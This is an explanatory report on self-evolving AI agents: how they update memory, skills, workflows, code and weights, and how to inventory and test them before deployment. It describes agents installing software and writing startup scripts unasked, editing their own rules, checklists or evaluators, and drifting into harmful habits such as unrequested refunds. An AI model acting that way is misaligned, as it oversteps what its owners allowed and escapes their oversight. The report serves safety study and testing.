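# How self-evolving AI agents and their networks form and change, and how to study them before deployment at scale

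## What a self-evolving agent is

A self-evolving AI agent is a program that is built around a language model and makes lasting changes to itself as it works. It may add to its own memory, write new tools, rearrange the steps it follows to do a task, rewrite its own code or retrain its model, all without a person approving each change. Such agents can also exchange messages, files and tools, so a change in one can reach others. The field is young. Two broad surveys appeared in the summer of 2025, and by October 2026 *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) drew on 683 papers from this and neighbouring fields.

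People build self-evolving agents because the environment an agent works in keeps changing. Fang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents*, give the example of a customer-service agent that meets new products, revised company policies and unexpected requests. Engineers can reconfigure it by hand each time, but that is laborious and scales badly.

### From language model to agent

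A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network is good at predicting the next piece of text in a vast body of writing. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. The developer then normally freezes the weights, so using the model doesn't change them. The model can take into account only the text in its context window, the limited span it can process at once. Yesterday's conversation has no effect on today's answer unless other software puts it back into that window.

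An agent combines a model with a program that calls it repeatedly. The program sends the model a goal and a description of the available tools, such as a web search, a code interpreter and a payment system. The model returns text that names a tool and the input for it. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, until the task is done. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word "scaffolding" for the tools and the code that connects them to the model. Much of what an agent retains over time is stored in this scaffolding. Fang and colleagues distinguish short-term memory, which disappears when the task ends, from long-term memory, which remains.

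An agent's behaviour depends on the model and also on the text and code around it. Chen and colleagues show this with a single instruction to choose the fastest option for a certain user even at a higher price. The instruction is an untrusted claim on a web page, but a preference in the agent's long-term memory. It can steer many later tasks if it is in a workflow rule, and it can affect purchases if it is in the template for a tool call. The model and the wording are the same in all these cases. *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?* (Wang, 2026) points out that an agent can also get better at its job without a new model, for example by learning to choose the right tool or to check that a task is finished.

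### Four components and one rule

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, divide the changeable part of an agent into four components:

- the **model**, meaning the network and its weights;
- the **memory**, which holds text that outlasts a task, such as past episodes, lessons and user preferences;
- the **tools**, the functions and services that the agent can call;
- the **workflow**, the order of steps, checks and sub-agents through which the agent does a task, including the code that runs them.

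*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) separates memory from tools and workflow by form. Text that influences the model through its context window counts as memory, and executable code counts as tools or workflow. For example, written instructions for handling complaints are memory, while a program that forces every complaint through three steps is workflow. The model may ignore the instructions, but it cannot skip a step that the program enforces. A skill, a saved package of instructions that often includes code, can belong to both categories.

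Lin and colleagues write the change from one version of the agent to the next as

θ(t+1) = f(θ(t), τ(t), r(t))

θ (theta) is the agent's whole changeable state, made up of all four components, and t counts the update steps, so θ(t) is the agent before a step and θ(t+1) is the agent after it. The trajectory τ (tau) is the record of what the agent observed and did during the step, and what resulted. The feedback r may be a score, a written criticism or an outcome. The evolution function f is any procedure that turns θ(t), τ and r into θ(t+1). Shao and colleagues use the same rule, which *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) had earlier applied to whole systems of agents.

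In one case from Shao and colleagues, a service agent's memory comes to link refunds with good feedback. To apply the rule to this case, suppose a shop releases the agent, θ(0), with an empty memory. A customer complains about a late parcel, and the agent gives a refund. This exchange is τ(0), and the customer's five-star rating is r(0). Here f is one more call to the model, with an instruction to write down a lesson, and the result is a note that refunds please unhappy customers. The new version, θ(1), has the same model, tools and workflow as θ(0), plus one line of memory. At the next complaint, the software retrieves the note, the model reads it and offers a refund sooner, and another five-star rating leads to a firmer note. After dozens of customers, the agent offers refunds that nobody requested.

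This agent went wrong because r never accounted for the shop's money. Nobody attacked it, and no single step looks outrageous. Shao and colleagues describe designers as looking for the f that maximizes total utility over a series of tasks, where utility is calculated from trajectories and feedback. If that calculation counts praise but omits cost, a better f will only produce unwanted refunds faster.

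Under this rule, each version starts from the one before, so two copies that begin alike and serve different customers can end up as different agents. The procedure f can also change, since Lin and colleagues note that parts of f can be components of θ. If the service agent can edit its instruction for writing lessons, a single edit alters every later lesson. A weaker version of this effect occurs even when f never changes. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), a mathematical treatment of the software around the model, points out that updating an agent changes the agent that will generate later modifications. For example, the service agent can read its first note when it writes its second.

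### Inside the update loop

The letter f hides several operations. Chen and colleagues separate the loop into execution, feedback, candidate updates, selection and commitment, or in plainer words acting, feedback, proposing, selecting and saving. Acting produces the trajectory and feedback attaches a judgement to it. Proposing turns the two into a set of candidate changes, Δ(t). For the late parcel, the set might hold a note that refunds please customers and another that customers with late parcels want an apology and a delivery date. Selecting picks one candidate, δ*(t), or leaves the agent as it is. Two things bear on the choice: an estimate of how useful each candidate is, and a check on whether there is enough evidence of safety and permission to adopt it. Saving then applies the choice,

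θ(t+1) = U(θ(t), δ*(t))

where U is the operation that writes the change into the agent. It may also revise the change first, quarantine it or drop it.

The split matters for studying an agent because the same failure can have several causes. An agent that gives away too many refunds may have received feedback only from customers. It may have proposed only crude lessons, or proposed a good one and scored it too low. Or it may have saved a lesson about one late parcel as a rule for all complaints. The final transcripts would look alike in every case, but the fixes would differ. To tell the causes apart, an investigator needs a record of each step. Chen and colleagues ask that this record include the rejected candidates and the version of the evaluator that scored them. They warn that even a complete list of saved changes can mislead, because in some systems the evaluator evolves along with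 the agent, so its standard may have changed.

An agent can also save a note weeks before it has any effect, because the note does nothing until a later task causes the software to retrieve it. A symptom and its cause may therefore be far apart in the logs. Chen and colleagues add that success in one task is evidence that a lesson was useful there, but does not justify using it everywhere.

### Which systems qualify

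Lin and colleagues call an agent self-evolving only if its changes meet three conditions. Most software that changes while in use does not meet all three. The changes must be *directed*, meaning that an explicit or implicit signal of success steers them. They must be *lasting*, so that they shape behaviour in later sessions and not only in the current context window. And they must be *autonomous*, meaning that the agent determines when and what to change without a person approving each step, although designers may set outer limits.

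| System | Directed | Lasting | Autonomous | Self-evolving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that keeps nothing between conversations | no | no | no | no |
| Agent that appends every interaction to its memory | no | yes | yes | no |
| Model that its developer retrains on human ratings | yes | yes | no | no |
| Agent that writes, refines and reuses its own skills | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Lin and colleagues give Voyager as the example for the last row. It is an agent that plays the game Minecraft and stores working code as skills for later use. For the retrained model they name InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned to follow instructions from human ratings. OpenAI's staff, rather than the model, ran the training. Under the autonomy condition, an agent that asks its user to confirm every new memory falls outside the definition, but the same agent may qualify if the confirmation is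 switched off.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts a code change as self-evolution only if it persistently alters how the agent solves later tasks. Repairing a customer's program is therefore not self-evolution in itself, but an agent that rewrites its own testing routine and keeps the new version has changed itself.

Definitions differ on whether append-only memory is enough to make an agent self-evolving. Chen and colleagues call an agent self-evolving when its own experience updates reusable state and that update changes its later behaviour. They don't require a success signal to guide the update, so an agent that only accumulates old transcripts qualifies if those transcripts influence what it does. This broader definition is safer for predicting behaviour, because Shao and colleagues found that accumulated memory could produce harmful behaviour even when the model was unchanged.

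Other authors define self-evolving agents differently. Gao and colleagues require that updates come from the agent's experience, that they last, and that the agent have some means of starting its own exploration or learning. They describe a range rather than applying these requirements as a strict threshold. It runs from "proto-evolution", such as prompting that improves with feedback, to "strong self-evolution", in which the agent diagnoses and reconfigures itself. They regard full autonomy as still an aspiration. In Fang and colleagues' definition, agents optimise themselves with the aim of preserving safety and improving performance. That aim is reasonable, but if the definition requires agents to achieve it, it excludes those that get worse. Such agents exist, and *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) notes that newly saved material may interfere with abilities the agent already had.

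Some definitions are stricter. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) applies five tests, four for autonomous learning and one for self-reference. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) reserves the term for agents that produce their own learning signal, update themselves and then evaluate the result. Read strictly, that definition would exclude the refund agent, whose signal comes from customers. Counts of "self-evolving agents" from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking how each paper defines the term.

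### Agent networks

An agent network is a set of agents that can affect one another. Most today are teams run by a single actor, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's June 2026 research funding announcement, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, but networks that mix agents from many owners are beginning to appear.

The most visible route between agents is a message. According to *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025), a message both conveys information and changes the context from which the receiving model reasons next. *AEP* (2026) adds shared memory, delegated tool use and updates to long-term memory as routes by which risks can spread. An agent's output can also take on a different role when another agent receives it. The possible roles include instruction, evidence, memory, tool input and grounds for payment, according to *Blockchain Empowered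 Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026). Agents also meet through ordinary files, code repositories, tickets and registries, which are shared stores where agents or people publish skills for others to install. Many agents may also run on the same model, so retraining that model affects them all.

These routes matter more once agents can change themselves, because the update rule can make one agent's influence on another last beyond the current task. A message from agent A enters agent B's trajectory τ. If B keeps nothing, the influence ends with the task, but if B has an update loop, f can carry the message into B's θ, where it may shape later tasks and later messages to agent C. Agents that share a memory can influence each other without messages, because the same text is part of both agents' state. When one agent writes to it, the other changes too. In a network of shops, the refund lesson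 could spread between service agents by either route, even to agents whose own customers never praised a refund.

### One version tested, another deployed

A safety test before release usually examines one fixed version of an agent, which Shao and colleagues call a "static snapshot". This is sensible for an agent that cannot change, because even if someone tricks it in a session, a reset restores the version that passed the test. A self-evolving agent keeps changing after the test, so customers may be using θ(500) when only θ(0) was tested, and a reset does not restore θ(0) by default. Lin and colleagues point out that the same trick can end up in long-term memory, in a new tool or in the weights, and persist after the person behind it has gone.

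Testing the update rule f as well helps, but later versions also depend on the tasks and feedback the agent will meet, which a tester has to guess. The guess may be wrong because the agent can change which requests it receives. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* assumes in its basic setting that users' tasks do not depend on the agent, and treats tasks that respond to the agent as a separate case. The service agent would break the basic assumption once people learned that it hands out refunds, because more of them would come to ask for one.

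The gap widens again in a network, because part of each agent's experience then consists of what other changing agents produce. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* defines a class of risks that arise from interaction and that no evaluation of a single model can reveal. In *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the research agenda behind the funding call, Schmidt Sciences asks for test environments in which populations of agents interact over extended periods with realistic tools and memory. Whoever approves a release therefore needs to ask which versions the agent could turn into, after which experiences and alongside which other agents. The first step is to list everything in the agent that can change.

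## Listing what an agent can change around its model

An agent whose model is fixed can still change its memory, tools and workflow, and each change leaves a file or database entry. An inventory lists where these are stored and, for each place, how changes are made and who or what judges them. These details matter because a rule that passed a test deserves more trust than one the model only wrote down.

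### Memory

Noah Shinn and colleagues published one of the simplest designs, Reflexion, in 2023. The agent attempts a task and an evaluator judges the attempt. Depending on the task, the evaluator compares the answer with a known one, runs tests on the code, or applies a crude rule, such as counting an attempt as failed when the agent keeps repeating the same action. After a failure, the model receives the transcript and the verdict and writes a short critique of what went wrong. The software adds this critique to the agent's memory, and the agent reads it before trying the same task again. The memory typically holds at most three critiques, so old ones soon drop out. Nobody checks the critiques, so if the model blames the wrong step, the mistake goes into memory and only further failures can expose it.

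ExpeL, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues introduced later that year, carries lessons over to new tasks. The agent first collects successes and failures on a set of training tasks. The model then compares failed and successful attempts at the same task, looks for patterns across successes on different tasks, and maintains a list of general rules. It can add or edit a rule, or vote for or against one. A new rule starts with two points. Each edit or favourable vote adds a point, each unfavourable vote removes one, and the software deletes any rule that reaches zero. On a new task, the agent sees the whole list and a few past successes on similar tasks. The same model writes the rules and votes on them, so a plausible but useless rule may survive for a long time.

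Later designs had to deal with memories that grow large. In 2025 Qizheng Zhang and colleagues reported a run in which a model repeatedly rewrote its whole memory, and a single rewrite shrank it from 18,282 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 122. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no accumulated memory. Their method, Agentic Context Engineering, stores lessons as separate entries, each with a count of how often it helped or did harm. One model call extracts lessons from a transcript, another turns them into small additions, and ordinary code merges these into the store. An inventory should therefore note how much of a memory one update can replace, because a model that rewrites the whole file can delete any entry.

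### Tools

Voyager, a Minecraft agent built by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues in 2023, shows how an agent can create, store and reuse skills. The model proposes a goal that suits the agent's current equipment and surroundings, such as making an iron pickaxe. The software retrieves the five most relevant skills from a library, and the model writes a program that may call them. The game runs the program and returns error messages and the new state of the world. A separate model call then judges whether the agent reached the goal. If the agent failed, the model gets a critique and rewrites the program, for up to four rounds. Once the agent succeeds, the software saves the program as a new skill, with a short description that later searches use to find it. New skills can call old ones, so a flaw in an old skill can affect skills written much later. A list of an agent's skills is therefore more useful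 if it shows which ones depend on which.

Alita, which Jiahao Qiu and colleagues published in 2025, starts with very few tools and makes others as it needs them. The model first checks whether a task requires a tool it lacks. If so, it searches the web for open-source code, writes a script around what it finds, and runs the script in an isolated environment. The software gives working scripts a standard interface, the Model Context Protocol, and stores them for reuse. To answer a test question about a number mentioned by the narrator of a YouTube video, the agent found a public code library for downloading subtitles and built a tool on top of it.

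This is a weaker test than Voyager's. In Minecraft, the agent's inventory shows whether it has the pickaxe, but a subtitle tool can run without errors and still return the wrong text. The tool also includes code that strangers wrote and may later change. Useful tools also tend to stay, which Lin and colleagues describe as a ratchet in which a dangerous tool that has proved useful persists through all later versions of the agent.

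### Workflow

AFlow, published by Jiayi Zhang and colleagues in 2024, automatically searches for better workflows. It represents a workflow as a program that calls a language model at one or more points, so changing the program changes the workflow's steps. For a mathematics problem, the program might prompt the model for three solutions, take the most common answer and then prompt the model to check it.

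The search builds a tree in which every node is a complete workflow. The root is a bare template, and each branch is one modification of the workflow above it. AFlow uses a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that spends most of its trials on promising branches but keeps trying some of the others. Each round has four steps:

1. The software selects a workflow to modify from among the best so far and the original template.
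2. A model reads that workflow's code, its score and the record of earlier modifications to it, and proposes a change, such as a new prompt or an extra checking step.
3. The software runs the new workflow several times on a set of validation problems and averages the scores.
4. It records the change and whether the score rose or fell, so that later rounds can avoid repeating a failure.

The chance of selecting workflow i in the first step is

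P(i) = λ/n + (1 − λ) · exp(α(s(i) − s(max))) / Σ exp(α(s(j) − s(max)))

where n is the number of candidates, s(i) is the score of workflow i, s(max) is the best score, and the sum runs over all candidates j. The first term gives every candidate the same small chance, and the second favours high scores. λ sets the balance between the two terms and α sets how strongly score differences count. Suppose three workflows score 60, 58 and 50 points, with λ = 0.2 and α = 0.4. Their chances are then about 61%, 31% and 8%. The weakest still gets a turn now and then, which matters because a poor workflow may be one modification away from a good one.

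AFlow scores workflows on a set of problems with a scoring rule, which is harder to game than a model's votes on its own notes. But a step that guards against something the problems never test doesn't raise the score, and the search may replace it with one that does. AFlow normally runs before anyone uses the finished workflow. An inventory of such a system has to establish whether the search can run again after release, and who can start it.

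### An OpenClaw agent, file by file

OpenClaw is open-source software that connects messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Discord to an agent on the owner's computer. The agent has a workspace folder with plain text files for its identity, rules and memories. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), the software inserts several of these files into the model's context on every turn. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) explains that the surrounding software selects which files enter the prompt, but the model can write their contents. An OpenClaw agent can therefore rewrite a good part of its own prompt.

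The identity file, SOUL.md, holds the agent's persona, tone and limits. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* ends with the words "This file is yours to evolve". It includes a request that the agent tell the user about any change, but no approval step. Another file, AGENTS.md, holds operating rules. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* lists it as a file that only humans write, but the starter text in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* includes an instruction for the agent to update the file when it learns a lesson. An investigator should list the agent as a possible writer of AGENTS.md unless a file permission prevents it.

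Memory has several layers. As it works, the agent appends observations to a dated daily note. Before the software condenses a conversation that has grown too long, it runs a silent extra turn in which the agent can save anything important. A scheduled process called dreaming decides what moves from the daily notes into the long-term file, MEMORY.md. Fixed code ranks the candidates by signals such as how often the agent has recalled them and for how many different queries. It excludes anything from an untrusted source, such as a web page. A model call then merges the remaining candidates into the file. To guard against the sort of collapse that Zhang and colleagues saw, the software rejects a rewrite that would lose more than a set fraction of existing entries.

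The agent can also edit MEMORY.md directly, bypassing dreaming's selection, and the starter text encourages this in private chats with the agent's owner. The starter text also forbids loading MEMORY.md in group chats, so a tester who meets the agent only in a group may miss much of what it has learned.

An agent can save or repair a skill in the middle of a task, and a background review later looks for lessons the agent missed. According to OpenClaw's *Self-learning*, a review starts once a conversation has had ten model iterations since the last review, followed by about 30 seconds of quiet. The software then prompts the model with a copy of the conversation to check whether anything in it would help with similar tasks later. Each review makes at most one change, and most make none. The model judges whether a lesson is worth saving, while code checks the format and scans for security problems.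 Unlike Voyager, the review can't try out the skill, because the software disables every tool except the one that edits skills. OpenClaw's *Skill Workshop* says changes take effect immediately by default, but owners can switch to a mode that saves them as drafts to check first.

The periodic wake-up, or heartbeat, makes the agent act when nobody has written to it. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat* gives a default interval of 30 minutes, or an hour with some types of login. At each heartbeat, the software prompts the agent to read and follow a checklist, HEARTBEAT.md. The starter text lets the agent edit this checklist, so it can add a task today and act on it tomorrow without a new request. OpenClaw limits this loop somewhat, since heartbeat sessions neither trigger skill reviews nor supply candidates for dreaming.

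| What changes | What triggers it | Who can write to it | How long it lasts | Old version kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md (identity) | Agent's or owner's decision | Agent, owner | Until someone edits it | Only in a backup |
| AGENTS.md (rules) | A lesson or an owner's edit | Owner; in practice also agent | Until someone edits it | Only in a backup |
| Daily notes | Ordinary work; a long conversation | Agent, owner | Until someone deletes them | Only in a backup |
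| MEMORY.md (long-term memory) | Dreaming; a request; agent's own edit | Dreaming, agent, owner | Until replaced or removed | Yes for dreaming; otherwise only in a backup |
| Learned skills | Hard task, faulty skill or background review | Agent, owner | Archived after 30 days without use | Yes, the latest ten |
| HEARTBEAT.md (wake-up checklist) | Agent's or owner's decision | Agent, owner | Until someone edits it | Only in a backup |

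The backup in the last column is usually a Git repository, which stores successive versions of files. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* recommends one, and OpenClaw creates it for new workspaces if Git is installed. But Git keeps only the versions committed to it, so if the agent edits SOUL.md three times between commits, the first two versions are lost.

Such a table describes one release of the software. OpenClaw's *Skill workshop plugin*, a page for an earlier design, describes skill writing as experimental and off by default. Later releases held new skills as proposals until the user approved them, as Lin and colleagues found in version 2026.6.2. OpenClaw now applies new skills immediately by default. For skills, an ordinary software update thus gave OpenClaw the autonomy that Lin and colleagues require in their definition of a self-evolving agent.

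### Hermes, an agent built to evolve

Hermes does much the same job as OpenClaw, but its developer, Nous Research, designed it around self-evolution. The company's *Hermes Agent* calls Hermes the only agent with a built-in learning loop, but this is no longer true because OpenClaw now reviews its own conversations by default.

Lin and colleagues examined the code of Hermes version 0.15.1 in June 2026. A background agent reviews recent conversations at regular intervals and writes new skills as executable Python files. By default, the security scanner doesn't check these skills. Another module, the Curator, merges skills from several agents. It checks their formatting but not what the code does, then passes them on to other agents without recording where they came from or keeping earlier versions to restore. In the inventory table, a Hermes skill would therefore have "no" in the last column,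 and its list of writers would include other agents.

Lin and colleagues described OpenClaw as learning through an add-on that stored lessons as data, which cannot run by itself. They saw this as a basic difference between the two designs, but it was never complete. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) had already pointed out in April that OpenClaw's skill folders may hold scripts that run directly on the computer without the model inspecting them. The difference has since shrunk, because OpenClaw agents now write their own skills, which may also contain scripts. The designs now differ mostly in record-keeping, as OpenClaw scans each new skill and saves the previous version before every change.

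The wake-up also differs in Hermes, where a heartbeat belongs to one conversation. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* gives the example of checking a software deployment every ten minutes. The heartbeat's prompt arrives as an ordinary user message, so a transcript alone may not show whether a person or a timer started the work.

Agents can also move between the two systems. Nous Research supplies a script that copies an OpenClaw agent's identity file and skills into Hermes, converts its memories, and merges its list of approved commands into the Hermes agent's list. A new Hermes agent may start with memories and skills that another agent built up over months. OpenClaw can also import memories from Hermes, but it keeps them in a separate folder that the agent has to search.

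### How an inventory fails

The most common gap in such a list is probably an overlooked file. OpenClaw stores learned skills outside the workspace, next to the agent's settings, so searching or backing up the workspace misses them. Reminders tied to an event, such as mentioning the changelog when a release comes up, are stored in a database rather than a text file. Agents also add software and files of their own. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page from a research group at Northeastern University, describes agents that needed email and installed a mail program without instructions. When browser components disappeared after a restart, the agents reinstalled them and, to prevent a repeat, wrote a startup script that no list based on OpenClaw's documentation would have included.

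The agent's own logs don't record every change. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* warns that the software does not fully track changes made through the command line or by outside programs. It is safer to take a snapshot of the whole machine before and after a trial period and account for every difference. The snapshots still miss whatever the agent keeps elsewhere. The Bau Lab agents had email accounts and posted on a social network for agents, and an old message in a mailbox can affect an agent as much as an old note on its disk.

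Sometimes the investigator lists the right file but mistakes its role, because text saved as a note can later be read as an instruction. OpenClaw does this deliberately in USER.md, which stores the owner's preferences as commands beginning with words such as "Always" or "Never". If a shop owner praises one refund, the entry might read "Always refund late parcels". OpenClaw's *Memory overview* recommends that any note that will steer later actions include its conditions, expiry date and source. But this is advice to the writer, and the same page cautions that memory cannot enforce a policy.

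OpenClaw also labels text by origin, to keep outside material from being followed as instructions. After the agent reads a web page, the software treats everything the agent writes in the rest of that turn as untrusted. Only some tools set this label, and reading a local file does not. If the agent saved a web page to disk, opened the file the next day and wrote down a lesson from it, OpenClaw would class the lesson as the agent's own. An inventory should therefore trace a text from where it enters to where the model reads it.

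Tools from outside cause a different problem, because they can change even when the agent does nothing. Alita's subtitle tool relies on a public code library whose maintainers may release a new version at any time, and agents can also install whole skills from registries. The entry for such a tool needs the exact version and a hash, a short value computed from the file that changes whenever the file does. The tool's name is not enough, because in OpenClaw, for example, a skill in the workspace overrides a built-in skill of the same name. The agent can therefore be using the workspace skill while the original remains unchanged on the disk.

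The assumption that the model itself stays fixed also needs checking. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* lists a tool that an OpenClaw model can call to change which model the current session runs on.

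## Checking whether an agent can rewrite its own code or retrain its own model

An OpenClaw agent can switch to another model, which is a limited change because that model already exists and people can test it. Some agents can also rewrite the program that runs them or produce new weights for their own model. These changes can affect the part of the agent that evaluates changes. For example, OpenClaw uses a model call to decide whether a lesson is worth saving, so retraining the model would also affect that decision.

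### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite increases its expected utility. Nobody can produce such proofs for a practical agent. Even a change that sounds useful, such as adding a tool for running tests, may confuse the agent if the tool was designed for a different setup. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaced the proof with a test. Its system changes the code around a frozen model and measures what happens.

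The archive starts with a single coding agent, which has one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each iteration, software outside the agents picks a parent from the archive. An agent's chance of selection rises with its score and falls with the number of children it already has. If we simplify the selection weight to the score divided by one plus the number of children, an agent that solves 40% of tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.08, while one that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.30. The software is therefore nearly four times as likely to pick the weaker agent, because that agent has no children yet.

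The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes a feature that might help. The software gives the proposal back to the parent as an ordinary programming task, and the parent implements it in its own code. The resulting child first takes ten benchmark tasks that check whether it can still edit code, then further tasks that estimate how good it is. The software adds the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores below its parent, and discards it otherwise.

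Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on SWE-bench, which has problems from existing Python projects, and 80 on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages. On SWE-bench, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks, up from 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Some of the gap between the two final Polyglot scores probably comes from selection, since an agent chosen for the best of many noisy scores tends to have been lucky or to have happened to suit those tasks. The final score should therefore come from tasks that were not used to choose the agent.

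Most of the edits were features a human programmer might have added. The original agent could only view and replace whole files, whereas later ones could view a few lines and replace a single string. Later agents could also make several attempts at a task and use another model call to choose the best. These features still helped when Zhang and colleagues changed the model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original. With o3-mini the difference was smaller, 33.0% against 23.0%, so a tester who has measured a code change with one model needs to measure it again with the next.

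Two comparison runs help explain the gains. In one, the original agent wrote every modification, so gains in coding ability never improved later modifications, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, the system had no archive and always modified its latest working version. It made very little progress because one poor edit held back every later version. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their parents. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a greedy version of the system, which favours the top scorers, reached only 39.7%.

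An archive may not always be necessary, though. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes an agent that edited itself and raised its score from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench. Zhang and colleagues class it as hill-climbing, a search that builds on the best version so far. The two methods were tested on different subsets, so we can't tell from their scores which is better.

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change its archive or the rule for picking parents. Its agents ran in isolated environments with time limits, and the researchers could trace every edit through the archive. They found no harmful behaviour but warn that the loop could amplify misaligned behaviour over generations if the benchmark leaves out safety. The refund agent has the same problem with its notes.

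### What the successors changed

Later systems kept the archive and changed how they choose and edit agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges a potential parent by its whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, describe the rule. For each agent a, the software draws a random number from the distribution

Beta(κ(1 + S), κ(1 + F))

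where S and F are the numbers of tasks that the clade has solved and failed, and κ controls how much the draws vary. The agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. Suppose agent A solved 12 of 20 tasks and its children 10 of 30, while agent B solved 9 of 20 and its children 24 of 30. A is the better programmer, but B's clade has 33 successes to A's 22. The average draw is 34/52, or about 65%, for B and 23/52, or about 44%, for A, so B will usually win. The system reached 56.7% on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, which is 34 tasks.

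The Mendel Gödel Machine, which Liu and colleagues published in August 2026, gives the editing agent more evidence than its predecessors, which usually worked from one failed attempt. A single failure can have many possible causes. If an agent fails one task that requires searching, editing and testing, and another that requires editing and a long context, a single defect behind both failures would have to be in the editing. The system can show an agent two of its own attempts at different tasks, or how a different lineage handled a task the agent failed.

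With this method, the Polyglot score of an agent running on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, rose from 50.8% to 93.3%. The evolved code scored 96.9% when the researchers moved it to DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports a score of 78.3% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks (47 solved). The newer search method accounts for only part of the advance since 2025, because the models also changed. The starting score on Polyglot had risen from 14.2% to 50.8%.

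Borrowing between lineages makes it harder to use the archive to trace where a change came from. The failing agent writes its own version of what it saw in the other agent's attempt, but the archive links the child only to its main parent. An investigator who traces a faulty agent's ancestry could miss the lineage that supplied the idea. The record of each edit should include every transcript the editing agent read.

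The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine get better at editing, but they follow an editing procedure that people fixed. Its successor, Hyperagents, lets agents change part of that procedure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a single editable program containing an agent that does tasks and a "meta agent" that modifies both itself and the task agent. Hyperagents needs a capable model, and in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026), three open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, produced only empty or broken edits when they ran it.

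These systems mostly search on benchmarks before anyone relies on the result. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) places Live-SWE-Agent in the same family, but this agent changes its own tools while working on a software problem.

Developers also have a reason to let the evaluator change. Alex Iacob, a doctoral student at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) that such an agent's progress stalls once it has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish. But a rising score is hard to interpret when the test changes, so a tester also needs a second, fixed test that the agent never sees.

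### Training on self-made tasks

A model can also help train itself. *Self-Adapting Language Models*, by Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), describes SEAL, which writes its own training examples and settings when it receives new information. The resulting update permanently changes its weights. *Absolute Zero*, by Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), goes further by using no outside training tasks. Its model invents programming puzzles and learns by solving them.

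Each puzzle comes from a program, an input and the output that the program produces. For example, a program might double a number and add three, so an input of 5 gives an output of 13. The model may have to work out the output from the program and input, find an input that gives 13, or write a program that fits examples of inputs and outputs. Ordinary software runs the code, rejects invalid puzzles and checks the answers.

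The same model has two roles. As proposer, it sees some earlier puzzles and writes a new one that differs from them. As solver, it attempts the puzzle several times, and the software calculates s, the share of attempts that succeed. The proposer's reward is

r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and r = 1 − s otherwise

The proposer earns a reward of 0.75 for a puzzle that the solver gets right in two attempts out of eight, and 0.25 for one it gets right in six. Puzzles that the solver always or never gets right earn the proposer nothing, because the solver has little to learn from them. The solver gets 1 for a correct answer, and both roles lose points for badly formatted responses. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the weights so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. As the solver improves, old puzzles become too easy to earn the proposer much, which pushes it towards harder ones.

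Larger models gained more, with average improvements of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points for versions with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Two 7-billion-parameter models also gained 10.9 and 15.2 points in mathematics, although they had trained only on code puzzles. Python can reliably check whether an answer is right, but not whether a puzzle teaches anything desirable. Zhao and colleagues saw a version based on Llama 3.1 occasionally write worrying passages in its reasoning, which they called an "uh-oh moment". Other researchers have since measured how self-training affects refusals and other safety scores.

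By November 2026, a model could change its weights without training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a language model edits its weights directly and gets better at mathematics over successive rewrites. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) applies the method to agents acting in an environment. The agent finds a direction in its own internal activity and makes a rank-one update to one layer. This replaces a table of weights W with W + uvᵀ, where u and v are two lists of numbers. For a 5,000 by 5,000 table, u and v contain 10,000 numbers in total but can change all 25 million weights. Agents with this edit completed more tasks in fewer steps, but of the four model sizes, only the one with 27 billion parameters found an edit that held up.

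An agent can also intervene during training. The company doubleAI reports in *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) that it put an agent inside a neural network's training run, where the agent could change the data, the objective, the update rule and the network's architecture. Because the objective defines success in training, the agent could directly change how the network was judged.

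### An agent that replaced its own model

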